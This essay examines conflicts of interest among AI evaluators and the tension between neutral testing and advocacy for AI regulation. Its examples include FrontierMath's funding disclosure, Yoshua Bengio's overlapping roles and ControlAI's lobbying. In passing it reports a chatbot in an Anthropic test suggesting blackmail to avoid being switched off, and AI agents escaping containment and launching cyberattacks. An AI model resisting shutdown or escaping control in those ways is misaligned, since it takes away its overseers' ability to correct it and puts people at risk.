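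Both men's earlier work was public, and neither case shows that a finding was wrong. Defenders of AEF-1 could also argue that section 2.4 already requires disclosure of any relevant conflict, including a recent job. But a checklist is meant to remind people of what they might overlook, and the forum could fix this one by adding a period of two or four years.

Bak-Coleman also criticizes section 2.2 for barring control by the company under test but not by its competitors. OpenAI could control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic, or the reverse, without breaking that rule. He gives a milder, real example. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that Goodfire, an AI research company, would be one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements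 do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

When American heart specialists write clinical guidelines, they treat a panel member with ties to a company as conflicted even if the guideline concerns a competitor's product. That member may join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations. Transluce's minimum rule on recusal is weaker because it keeps an OpenAI shareholder away from OpenAI's systems but not from Anthropic's.

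To show how the remaining gaps might combine, Bak-Coleman invents an evaluator called Andy. Andy gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, who runs it, and starts an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity. Their father has also invested in the company. While Andy is evaluating it, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary. He worries that an unfavourable assessment would lose him the job and any future invitation, so he writes a favourable one. Bak-Coleman argues that no specific question on AEF-1's checklist would catch any of this.

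The family tie is fairly easy to deal with, because the forum could extend its questions beyond spouses and dependents to siblings and parents. Close friends and former colleagues are harder. Many people in the field live in the same few cities, so a complete list would be long and would intrude on private lives.

Disclosure does little to reduce the conflict of interest that comes from wanting future access. Every embedded evaluator would like the company to invite it back, so disclosing this doesn't help readers judge any particular evaluator. The forum's letter proposes protection against retaliation and funding that continues after an unflattering report. Leicht's plan to have outsiders hire the evaluators would go further, because the company would no longer choose them.

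The criticism about donors' holdings is the one closest to the public attacks on METR. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 allows an evaluator's donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Evaluators could ask each large donor whether much of its wealth depends on such a company, and publish the answer. Some donors would dislike the question, and an evaluator with few other sources of funding might hesitate to ask it.

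### How late disclosure hurt FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, released a mathematics test called FrontierMath in November 2024. It consisted of unpublished problems so hard that the leading models solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%. Around the same time, Epoch added a note to its paper acknowledging OpenAI's support for the test.

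Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known that OpenAI was paying. In January 2025 a contractor complained about this on the forum LessWrong, and it emerged that OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, replied that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder. Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, but outsiders could not check this.

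Epoch then published the terms. OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and could see the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch would hold back to test whether models did equally well on unseen material. When Epoch later produced a harder set of problems, it disclosed OpenAI's funding and access.

Nobody has shown that OpenAI cheated, but many readers were already suspicious when Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025 and got a score of about 10%. The result had a possible innocent explanation, because OpenAI had released a different version of the model from the one it tested in December, and Epoch used a different selection of problems. Epoch would have persuaded people more easily if it had disclosed the funding at the start.

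The failure began with a contract that, by the time the test was ready, prevented Epoch from telling its own contributors who was paying. An evaluator that wants to disclose its ties therefore has to secure the right to do so before it accepts the money, as METR did with its right to report redactions.

### What experiments have found

Disclosing a conflict of interest may change how advisers behave, sometimes for the worse. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Participants guessed the value of coins in jars that they saw only briefly and from a distance, with advice from someone who had looked more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate. Others earned more if it was high, and only some of the participants they advised knew about this incentive.

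Advisers with an incentive to be accurate suggested about $16.50 on average. Those with a hidden incentive to push the guess up suggested about $20, and those whose incentive was disclosed suggested about $24. Participants who knew of the conflict discounted the advice, but not by enough. Their average guess was about $18, compared with $17 when the conflict was hidden and $14 when there was none. Disclosure left participants worse off and raised their advisers' pay. The researchers suggested that advisers exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected, and that they felt freer to mislead people who had been warned.

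Unlike these advisers, AI evaluators have reputations to protect, because other researchers can check at least some of their findings and they will want people to believe their next report. But readers of a conflict statement, like the participants, can know about a tie and still not know how far to adjust for it.

Disclosure works better when people can still avoid the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. When advisers would have to disclose the conflict, more of them rejected it and gave better advice. On this evidence, much of the benefit of a policy like Transluce's may come when staff are deciding whose money to take, before readers see any disclosure.

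Disclosure can make some readers trust research less without making them better judges of it. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) gave 269 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials that varied in quality and stated funding source. The odds that doctors would be willing to prescribe a drug were about half as high when the stated funder was a drug company rather than the US National Institutes of Health. The doctors marked down rigorous trials as well as weak ones. A careful evaluator that discloses a tie might lose trust in the same way.

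Expert readers may not react to disclosures at all. In a trial covering 1,480 papers submitted to a medical journal, Leslie John and colleagues (2019) gave only some reviewers the authors' conflict statements. The statements made no significant difference to the reviewers' ratings. Safeguards may also have little effect on readers. John Besley and colleagues (2019) tested descriptions of procedures for managing conflicts in research and found that these had little influence on how fair people thought the research was.

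Scientists can also disclose values, such as a strong concern about AI risk. Kevin Elliott and colleagues (2017) ran two online experiments about a fictional scientist studying bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics. In some versions the scientist first stated a commitment to public health or to economic growth. The scientist assessed the evidence in one experiment and recommended a policy in the other. Stating values tended to reduce the scientist's credibility, but the effect depended on whether the reader shared those values, whether the conclusion went against them, and whether the scientist was recommending a policy.

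Daniel Hicks and Emilio Lobato (2022) repeated the study with a larger sample. Participants placed more trust in a scientist who valued public health than in one who valued economic growth, which suggests that audiences respond to which values a scientist states as well as to the fact of stating them. An evaluator who admits to worrying about AI might therefore gain trust with one audience and lose it with another.

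None of this research tested AI evaluators or hostile commentators. It does make it hard to believe that disclosure reliably increases trust.

### When disclosure helps an attacker

Critics can easily quote a tie that an organization has disclosed. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and Gyges used the statement as his first piece of evidence against METR. Bak-Coleman linked to METR's own report as the source for the job talks. Neither critic could have made the point so easily if METR had not disclosed this information.

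Even so, both used the facts to argue about whether METR should be doing this work, which is what disclosure is meant to allow. If METR had stayed silent, a former colleague or a journalist could have revealed the facts instead, and METR would not have received the credit Gyges gave it for candour.

Disclosing a tie early and then managing the conflict protects an evaluator most. Disclosing that an evaluator held shares and took no part in the work gives critics much less to use against a report than disclosing the shares alone. Evidence that others can check also helps. A list of ties attached to a heavily redacted report provides no such evidence and doesn't show how the conflicts were managed, and an opponent can copy it straight into a post.

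The tools also fit some ties better than others, since evaluators designed them mainly for links to AI companies. Bass's complaint, however, was partly that METR's funders also pay for campaigns and journalism about AI risk. Transluce's policy does not require it to disclose which of its donors fund advocacy groups. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* lists political and ideological conflicts among current concerns for evaluators but says more research is needed on how to gauge them.

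Evaluators could start by naming any large funder that also pays for AI campaigns, and any report author who has recently worked on such a campaign. Opponents can usually find this out already. Recusal is less useful here, because an evaluator can take a shareholder off a project, but removing everyone who worries about AI would leave it with few staff.

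## The case for separate spokespeople and clear rules on who speaks for whom

Most people know an organisation through whoever speaks for it. A viewer who sees a scientist on the news will probably remember the face and the warning, and may never learn which of the scientist's employers the warning came from. If so, separate boards and published donor lists do little good when the same person presents test results one day and demands a new law the next. An expert body's staff will have opinions about AI, but the body can decide who speaks for it and on what subjects.

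### Ways to divide the speaking

The simplest rule is to have different people present findings and policy demands. An evaluator's researchers would explain what they measured but decline to say what governments should do about it, and someone from an advocacy group would argue for legislation.

Keeping spokespeople separate is hard in a small field. Jeffrey Ladish founded Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies how AI systems can evade human control. He later decided that the field had plenty of research but too few people explaining it to the public, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. He has since appeared in a viral video with Senator Bernie Sanders and in the trailer for a documentary. Palisade could ask someone else to present its experiments, but many people now know the organisation through him.

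A milder rule lets people say what they like as long as they label it as personal. Universities have long worked this way. The American Association of University Professors' 1940 statement on academic freedom says that professors who speak as citizens should make clear that they don't speak for their university, and that in return universities should not punish them for speaking. The label is easy to add, but its weakness is that the speaker still benefits from the job title.

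Formal testimony is easier to regulate because some disclosure rules already exist. Non-government witnesses before US House committees, for example, have to file a form that shows whom they represent. An evaluator could add its own rule that staff testify on its behalf only about work they took part in, and answer policy questions as individuals or not at all.

When someone signs an open letter with their job title, it looks like their employer's endorsement, yet the title is usually why the organisers wanted the signature. The organisers of *Pacing the Frontier*, the July letter from employees of AI companies, let people sign anonymously. In a copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved on 28 July, 267 of the 1,134 signatories had withheld their names. Anonymity protects employees, but readers have to take the organisers' word that the anonymous signatories work where they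 claim to. A neutral body could instead let staff sign without naming their employer, or ask them not to sign letters about policies that its findings bear on.

Climate science offers a precedent for rules on how leaders speak publicly. In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC after a series of controversies. The reviewers noted that critics had accused the panel's leaders of advocating particular climate policies, and warned that such advocacy could only hurt the panel's credibility. They recommended guidelines on who may speak for the IPCC and how, and the panel later adopted a communications strategy that included such guidance.

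### Independent SAGE and labels that don't survive shortening

During the covid pandemic, the British government took scientific advice from SAGE, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies. In May 2020 David King, a former government chief scientific adviser, set up a rival group called Independent SAGE. The official group had kept its membership secret, and the prime minister's chief adviser had attended some of its meetings. King's group met in public online. It also argued for particular policies, including an attempt to eliminate the virus from Britain, whereas SAGE gave evidence to ministers and left the decisions to them.

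Two groups with nearly the same name were therefore doing different jobs. A viewer unfamiliar with both could easily mistake Independent SAGE for a branch of the official group, perhaps the more trustworthy branch.

Some scientists worked with both groups. Susan Michie, a psychologist, advised SAGE on behaviour and was a member of Independent SAGE. In June 2021 she told Channel 5 News that she thought some social distancing and mask-wearing should continue indefinitely, and newspapers reported this as the opinion of a SAGE scientist. The description was accurate, but readers could not easily tell that she was giving her own opinion.

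King's group had a reasonable complaint about secrecy, and the borrowed name helped draw attention to it. But the name partly harmed the official advisers, who could be asked to answer for demands they had never made. A television caption has room for three or four words, so viewers will usually miss a distinction that takes a full sentence to explain. The Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund have much the same problem because they share a name.

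### Yoshua Bengio's two roles

Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, one of the highest honours in computer science, for research behind modern AI. He chaired the first two editions of the *International AI Safety Report*, which makes no policy recommendations, and he is also one of the world's most prominent campaigners for controls on AI.

The British government knew that Yoshua Bengio had campaigned on AI when it chose him to chair the *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month moratorium on advanced AI research, as Fortune (2023) reported, and he became chair later that year. The *International Scientific Report* (UK government, 2024) sets out the rules for its first edition, which gave him the final decision on its scope, writers and wording. The rules required openness about contributors' interests, but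 they did not limit what he could say elsewhere or require him to label it as his own view.

The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), deals with the problem in a disclaimer, which says that the contents do not necessarily represent the views of the chair, although he has "ultimate responsibility" for them. This protects Bengio from having to defend every sentence, but it doesn't tell readers that his own demands are separate from the report's findings. The contributors' page lists him as chair, with his university, the Mila research institute and LawZero, a non-profit he founded in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design.

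In March 2026 Bengio took on a similar post when the 40 members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI elected him co-chair along with Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. Members serve in a personal capacity, and the UN describes the panel's work as "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". When Bengio speaks for the panel, he mostly avoids prescribing policy. In a UN release, he said that science cannot currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm, and that policymakers need to understand these systems. Both statements are strong, but he didn't call for a particular law in either.

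Yoshua Bengio filled both roles when he addressed the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* begins with findings about AI agents that had escaped containment and launched cyberattacks. He then called for licences for the most advanced AI and compulsory liability insurance, and said developers should have to show independent experts that a system is safe to train. He did not say in what capacity he was speaking. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) introduced him as co-chair of the UN panel and then reported his policy proposals. When he briefed the Council by video a year earlier, the United Nations' *10005th Meeting (PM)* identified him by his university and LawZero. Both descriptions were correct, but calling him co-chair made his own proposals look more like the panel's.

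Two weeks after the speech, Bengio went further in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), an open letter published by Transformer. He told researchers at the leading companies that if they truly put safety first, it was time to leave. He addressed the letter to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work", and the byline carried only his name. His last documented term as chair of the *International AI Safety Report* had ended six months earlier, but he was still co-chair of the UN panel, and he mentioned his Security Council briefing in the letter.

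Bengio also had an interest in the outcome, because he was asking readers to leave companies that compete for staff with his own organisation, LawZero. He wrote that LawZero and groups like it lacked "time, and people like you". He was open about this, and his argument may well be right, but it is unusual for the co-chair of a neutral panel to ask people to leave companies that the panel covers. The following week, he and Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing laureate, joined 400 scientists in calling for an international AI regulator (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

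### Have critics or governments used his advocacy against the reports?

They have done so less than one might expect. At the Security Council meeting, Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, replied that rapid progress in AI was no reason to pause, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026). He was disagreeing about policy, and could have given the same reply to anyone who wanted to slow down.

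The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* does not list the United States among the countries that nominated advisers, although every country at the Bletchley summit had a seat on the original advisory panel. The Trump administration's general dislike of international AI governance explains this at least as well as any objection to Bengio. Other governments have kept backing him. He reported in his October letter that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work.

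Critics have mostly objected to money and overlapping appointments. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) attacked the UN panel over its links to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) examined Bengio's British posts. The government awarded Mila a £720,000 contract without competition, mainly because Bengio chaired the report and Mila could employ the report's staff. He also advises the Alignment Project, a government research programme that awarded LawZero a grant of up to £697,756, though the programme's advisory board has no part in choosing who gets grants. Kahl does not accuse Bengio of wrongdoing, but complains that each institution checks its own appointment and none has shown that it considered the appointments together.

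Before appointing a chair, an institution could ask what else the person campaigns for and agree with them on how they will describe themselves while campaigning.

The criticism most relevant to Bengio's advocacy is about what the panel's report covers. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) asked why the panel had focused so much on advanced AI and catastrophic risk and so little on the harms of existing systems, an emphasis that matched the research agendas of some of its most prominent members. They said they did not doubt anyone's integrity, but without a published method for choosing topics, readers could not tell whether the emphasis came from the evidence or from the membership. Labelling Bengio's speeches as personal views would not answer this criticism. If a campaigner helps decide what a neutral report covers, readers need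 to see how its topics were chosen.

Governments wanted someone as famous as Bengio to chair the *International AI Safety Report* partly because people listen to him, and he might well refuse a post that required silence on what he considers an emergency. A less famous scientist would have brought less attention to the findings. Two less restrictive options are for the lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, to present the findings in public, and for Bengio to begin each campaign speech by saying that he is not speaking for any panel. Some journalists would leave that sentence out, but he could still point to it.

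### Should experts stay out of other political arguments?

Bengio campaigns about AI, but some AI safety campaigners worry more about colleagues who post about other subjects. They distinguish professionals, whom people listen to because of what they know, from influencers, whose followers want their opinions on any subject. They argue that a professional who comments on a party dispute unrelated to AI gains almost nothing, because nobody came for that opinion and few will change their minds, while about half the audience may stop listening. An industry lobbyist can then show a politician the post instead of arguing about AI, and can also use it against the expert's colleagues.

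Concern about AI does not yet divide neatly by party, so on this view experts have a good deal to lose by taking sides on other political issues. The advice is to keep those opinions for private conversation and to answer unrelated questions with "that's outside my expertise", which experts, unlike politicians, can get away with saying. If a question does connect AI with another dispute, the expert should describe the main positions fairly and explain only how AI bears on them.

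This rule requires speakers to stay on the subject, but not to be neutral. The same campaigners are happy for an expert to demand a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). An evaluator that adopted only this rule would still have staff campaigning about the technology it tests.

Other people in the field reply that experts who keep carefully to their own subject are currently neither popular nor influential. Scientists have tried this approach on climate change and vaccines, with mixed results at best. Audiences are also good at guessing a speaker's politics, so silence may look like concealment. These critics want experts to say openly which of their statements are findings and which are personal opinions. A doctor might first report that outdoor gatherings spread less disease than indoor ones, and then add, as a personal opinion, that a particular protest is worth the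 risk. Listeners who disagree about the protest could still use the information about outdoor gatherings.

Defenders of restraint instead think doctors lost trust during the pandemic because some of them presented political judgements about protests as medical advice. If they are right, the damage came from mixing political judgement with medical advice, and either restraint or separate spokespeople could remedy it.

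Restraint can also work for campaigners. ControlAI, a British group that wants superintelligence banned, has kept its message narrow and persuaded more than 100 British politicians to support a statement about the risk of extinction. But an advocacy group's success doesn't show that quiet, neutral experts have influence.

Staying on the subject seems like sound advice for anyone who speaks for an evaluator, because an unrelated political post can't help readers judge a test result. The advice is less convincing for a professor or a campaigner with no institution to protect. Deleting old posts, which some campaigners suggest, is riskier than it looks, because a critic who finds a saved copy can write about the deletion too.

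### Paid creators

Safety groups have also begun to pay other people to speak. When The Philadelphia Inquirer wrote about this, ControlAI's own YouTube videos from 2025 and 2026 had just over 8,000 views in total. One paid collaboration with a creator reached 1.6 million views, and an episode it sponsored on the science channel SciShow reached 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute, another advocacy group, has funded 30 projects to make AI safety content and says on its application form that it plans to spend $100,000 a month.

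YouTube requires creators to declare paid promotion, and viewers then see a short notice on the video. That works tolerably well for a mattress advertisement, because viewers know the company wants to sell mattresses. But a viewer who reads that ControlAI sponsored a science video may not know that it campaigns for a ban, or whether it had any say over the script. A useful disclosure would state the sponsor's policy goal and any role it had in the script.

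Longer arrangements are harder to label. The Frame Fellowship supported about a dozen creators for eight weeks on condition that 60% of their content in that time dealt with AI's effects on society. Fellows could meet the condition with videos about jobs, without predicting disaster. Because no sponsor bought any particular video, a line on the creator's profile during the fellowship would describe the arrangement more clearly than a notice on a single video. It is uncertain how consistently creators disclose this kind of support.

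Viewers trust Hank Green, who helped create SciShow, because he explains science for a living and has no obvious stake in AI. In a statement to the newspaper, he said he took all the points of view seriously but leaned towards "it's silly to think AI would kill us". To his credit, he kept his own opinion, but that means an advocacy group paid to reach viewers through a channel they associate with a man who doubts its central claim.

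Hired spokespeople keep researchers out of the campaign, but the researchers then lose control of how others describe their work. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, covered a test by Anthropic in which a chatbot suggested blackmail as a way to stop people from switching it off. The video did badly until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found deep in the paper. It then got 10 million views. An evaluator in this position can publish a short, plain summary of its work, so that journalists can check the video against it.

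### The price of restricting staff

Strict rules on speech can also drive staff away, because many people join AI safety groups out of worry about AI and some would rather leave than keep quiet. The law may also limit such rules. California, where METR and many similar organisations work, bars employers from making rules that control their employees' political activities. An employer there can decide who speaks on its behalf, but it has much less freedom to control what staff say as individuals.

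Personal warnings can also reach people whom institutions can't. When the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote on social media that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight (Fortune, 2026). Few technical reports will reach a hundredth as many. If organisations silence their staff, the public will hear such warnings mainly from people who have already resigned and can no longer see what is happening inside.

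Even carefully labeling a statement as personal often fails to keep it from being attributed to the speaker's organization. The headline of Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) attributed the plea to whole companies, though the evidence included a blog post by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and what Axios itself called a "personal essay" by another OpenAI leader. Opponents have even less reason to respect such labels. One used a METR executive's views on immigration to introduce METR.

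A disclaimer helps less the more senior the speaker is, because outsiders reasonably assume that a chief executive's opinions affect what the organisation does. It would be sensible for an evaluator to be strictest with the few people who lead it or sign its reports, and to ask them to stay out of AI policy campaigns while they hold the job. Junior staff could keep nearly all their freedom, as long as they don't use the organisation's name.

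## The case for experts who advocate openly

Asking an evaluator's leaders to stay out of policy campaigns makes sense only if their reputation for neutrality does more good than their advice would. Many campaigners in AI safety doubt that it does. They think the field already has plenty of careful measurement and that hardly anyone in power acts on it. In their view, people who believe a technology could kill everyone should say so and say what governments should do about it.

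These campaigners want experts to act openly as what Pielke calls issue advocates. They are not asking anyone to slant test results.

### Findings need someone to argue for a response

Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, once responded to a new AI test by writing that "there is no scientific result that will do the advocacy work for us". She argued that people know too little about advanced AI, and the law has too few precedents for it, for a result to be enough on its own. A legislator who hears that a model solved 60% of a set of hacking problems doesn't know whether to be alarmed, or what to do if so. Another commentator correctly replied that experts also use such tests to track what AI can do, but that use doesn't help people who hoped the tests would change the law.

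Gabriel Alfour (2026) makes a related complaint about think tanks in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*. Alfour designed the campaign plan of ControlAI, the British group that wants superintelligence banned. He argues that most politicians have never heard that AI might cause human extinction, so the first job is to tell them. He says think tanks behave as if politicians had already heard the case and needed gentle persuasion. They therefore protect their respectability and stay within the Overton window, the range of ideas people currently treat as reasonable. According to Alfour, before ControlAI started on this plan, experts warned that politicians could not hear about extinction and recommended that the group focus on "current issues".

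Some campaigners go further and argue that evaluations do harm. They say an evaluation prevents a disaster only if a bad result stops a release, which depends on laws that other people have to fight for. They also argue that evaluations put the burden of proof on the wrong people. Companies should have to show that their models are safe, but now outsiders have to show that they are dangerous, often without pay and with only the access the company allows. Evaluators can't show that a model is safe either. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, states that its tests are not comprehensive and that it does not aim to call any system "safe".

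The point about missing laws is overstated, since the European Union, California and New York have all passed laws covering the most powerful models. But these laws mostly require developers to manage and report risks, and don't make a model's release depend on outside testing. Defenders of evaluations reply that stronger laws are easier to pass when the testers already exist, and cite American drug regulation as an example. In 1962, after the thalidomide scandal, Congress required drug makers to prove that their products worked, and it could give the job of reviewing that proof to an agency that had been reviewing drugs for safety since 1938.

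Even if the burden of proof moved to companies, someone competent would still have to judge each company's proof. Both the company and the public would have to believe the verdict, so a campaigner for a ban would be a poor choice for the job.

### How many researchers there are for each advocate

Campaigners often cite staff counts to support their case. In 2025 the head of the Center for AI Policy, a small Washington advocacy group unrelated to the Center for AI Safety, reviewed the websites and LinkedIn pages of people working on AI governance in the United States. He classed people with titles such as "researcher", "fellow" or "policy analyst" as researchers, and those in government relations or communications as advocates. He assigned managers and support staff to one group or the other by their organisation's main activity. He counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and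 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for each advocate.

Some researchers also talk to politicians, so he assumed that all researchers spent a tenth of their time on advocacy and were half as effective at it as professionals. The totals then came to roughly 180 and 65, a little under three to one.

Nobody else can check the count properly, because he kept the list private. He made what he called snap judgements about who worked on AI governance while he was trying to raise money for an advocacy group. He left out his own ten staff, and counting all of them as advocates would reduce the ratio of researchers to advocates to about 3.1. He also left out the 22 staff of Epoch AI, and counting them as researchers would raise the ratio to about 4. The ratio depends on who is counted, but researchers clearly outnumbered advocates.

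It is harder to say what the ratio should be. The person who made the count compares research to surveying on a building site, where a crew of two has no use for a full-time surveyor. The comparison works if the purpose of AI governance research is to help advocates, but companies, standards bodies and regulators use it too. He also excluded technical researchers, so his figures don't support turning the people who test models into campaigners. The figures also predate the tens of millions of dollars raised by groups such as Public First Action, so the balance has probably shifted.

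### Is there a duty to recommend?

Elmore's objection to neutrality is moral as well as practical. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she accuses effective altruists of "complicity in the greatest risk of our time" and of treating plain disapproval as bad manners. On this view, a job description doesn't excuse silence from someone who believes that AI companies may kill everyone and whom politicians would listen to.

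Other professions recognise part of this duty. If someone overrules an engineer's judgement in circumstances that endanger life, the American code of ethics for professional engineers requires the engineer to notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority. That is a duty to warn, and a neutral body can fulfil it by reporting an alarming result quickly and in plain words.

It is more doubtful that experts have a duty to choose the remedy. Someone who can measure how well a model hacks may not know whether licences, liability or a ban would work best. In a House of Lords debate on superintelligence (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 29th January 2026*, 2026), a speaker cited the Warnock committee as an example to follow. In 1984, this British inquiry into fertility treatment recommended banning experiments on human embryos more than 14 days old, and the limit later became law.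 The precedent shows that an expert body can recommend a definite rule and keep its authority. But the government had asked for recommendations, and they came from a committee chaired by a philosopher, Mary Warnock, rather than from a laboratory reporting its own results.

### Does neutrality keep evaluators quiet?

Evaluators who want to see unreleased models need the goodwill of the companies that make them. Barnes has described how companies can use this dependence to pressure critics without a formal threat. They may become a little less willing to collaborate, enforce confidentiality more strictly or, at worst, make life harder for a critic's colleagues. A researcher who stays silent to avoid this can call the silence neutrality, perhaps sincerely.

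Experts can also mislead people by staying silent. Critics say that when evaluators don't mention extinction, politicians assume that the experts see no emergency. One critic searched evaluators' websites for the word "extinction" and found two results for METR and one for Apollo Research. This is weak evidence, because METR's mission statement refers to "catastrophic risks", which most readers would find alarming enough. People have similarly misunderstood METR's role. Barnes wrote that METR published a clarification to dispel the idea that it officially oversaw all the leading companies and would tell everyone if something were badly wrong.

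An evaluator that campaigned would still depend on the companies for access, and they would have a better excuse to refuse it. PauseAI can criticise them freely because it asks them for nothing, but it can't inspect their unreleased models. A legal right of access would help evaluators more than campaigning would. METR has publicly disagreed with parts of Anthropic's risk reports without campaigning against the company, so an evaluator can criticise companies and stay neutral on policy.

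### Open advocacy and concealment

The argument from honesty is probably the best of the four. Some organisations that worry about catastrophe present themselves as ordinary think tanks with a general interest in technology. The head of the Center for AI Policy thought this failed whether or not politicians believed it. Those who did would have no particular reason to call that organisation when an AI emergency came, and those who didn't would know that it misrepresented itself.

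Concealment can also leave a message with almost no content. About ten civil society groups, most of which had publicly called for limits on dangerous AI, once sent a joint submission to an international consultation. They wrote repeatedly of "unacceptable risks" but didn't name one, not even cyberattacks, because they feared that officials who disagreed about a particular risk would dismiss the whole letter. One think tank spent two weeks deciding whether to sign, then declined and sent its own submission naming the risks. The others' plan was defensible, since they hoped a mild letter would get them a hearing, but officials could not have learned from it what the signatories most feared.

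Pielke's objection to stealth advocacy applies to groups like these, and they could resolve it by advocating openly. But an organisation that doesn't campaign can be just as honest by stating that its founders worry about catastrophic risk and that it takes no position on particular laws.

### What happened to the Center for AI Policy

People who advocate openly also need funding. The Center for AI Policy told Congress directly that AI might cause a catastrophe, and proposed that the government license the most powerful systems, with independent auditors and emergency powers. In two years its staff held 406 meetings with congressional staff, and three offices accepted its changes to their draft bills. Its licensing plan never came close to passing, and the organization ran out of money and closed in 2025.

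Most large AI safety donors had turned the centre down, although one, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, supported it. A former employee at first blamed a general dislike of advocacy among donors, but changed their mind after talking to people who knew the funding world. The centre had hired too quickly, lacked technical expertise and lost two founding members early over disagreements about direction. Donors also had a reason to be stricter with advocates than with researchers, because a poor campaign can make AI a partisan issue or help pass a bad law, while a poor research paper just wastes money.

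The same former employee estimated that direct advocacy received about 2.5% of AI safety funding, or about $20 million a year, but thought the true share could be from 1% to 15%. The range is wide because donors don't publish all their political grants. Gifts to lobbying groups also aren't tax-deductible, which discourages some donors.

This one closure shows how vulnerable such a group was when only a few donors might fund its work, though the group had too many management problems for its closure to show that donors punish plain speaking. Campaign money is easier to find now, but a quarter of Public First Action's money came from Anthropic, and a group that wanted to require licenses for Anthropic's models could hardly count on Anthropic's support.

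### What ControlAI has achieved

ControlAI has tested whether politicians will listen to someone who talks plainly about extinction. *The Direct Institutional Plan* proposes designing policies against superintelligence, then informing everyone who matters in the democratic process and persuading them to take a position. In practice, ControlAI's staff email politicians they have never met, brief those who reply, and ask them to sign a statement. About three full-time staff do this work in Britain. The latest totals come from ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* and its page on its American work.

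| Result | Figure | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| British lawmakers who support the campaign | More than 125 | Yes, ControlAI lists them by name |
| Canadian lawmakers who support the campaign | More than 30 | Partly, from lawmakers' public statements |
| Lawmakers briefed in Britain, the US, Canada and Germany | More than 400 | No, this is ControlAI's own count |
| British lawmakers who give their support after a briefing | About half | No, this is ControlAI's own count |
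| Messages sent to elected officials through its American campaign | More than 195,000 | No, this is ControlAI's own count |
| Bills introduced in the British Parliament | One, in September 2026 | Yes, in Parliament's records |

The rate of about half comes from *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026). That figure probably overstates how persuasive the briefings are, because politicians who agree to a meeting about superintelligence are likely to be more open to the idea than those who ignore the email.

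The British statement is also milder than the campaign's goal and does not ask for a ban. Signatories note that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads "have stated" that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They add in their own name that superintelligent AI would endanger national and global security. They then ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems, which for Labour MPs means holding their own party to its commitment.

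lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, compared the campaign with eight others in Britain. ControlAI gathered 125 signatures in 16 months, 93 from Westminster and 32 from the devolved legislatures. That is about 94 a year, against roughly 45 a year for Zero Hour, a climate campaign of similar size. Zero Hour was asking for support for a specific bill, however, which is a larger commitment. lgonza belongs to a volunteer group that some of ControlAI's staff founded, and disclosed this at the start.

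Parliament's own record is better evidence that ControlAI had some influence. Lord Fairfax thanked ControlAI for helping him prepare his speech when he opened a Lords debate in January 2026, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026). He then asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and promote an international ban, which is essentially ControlAI's programme. He described ControlAI as "a company working in this area". So even when a group campaigns openly, people who hear about it second-hand may not learn that it is campaigning.

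Support for a ban has since grown. In September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to back one (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Their letter went beyond asking for an old promise to be kept, because it supported a bill that ControlAI had drafted and the Labour MP Alex Sobel had introduced. The bill would create criminal offences, with possible prison sentences, to enforce a ban on developing superintelligence, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

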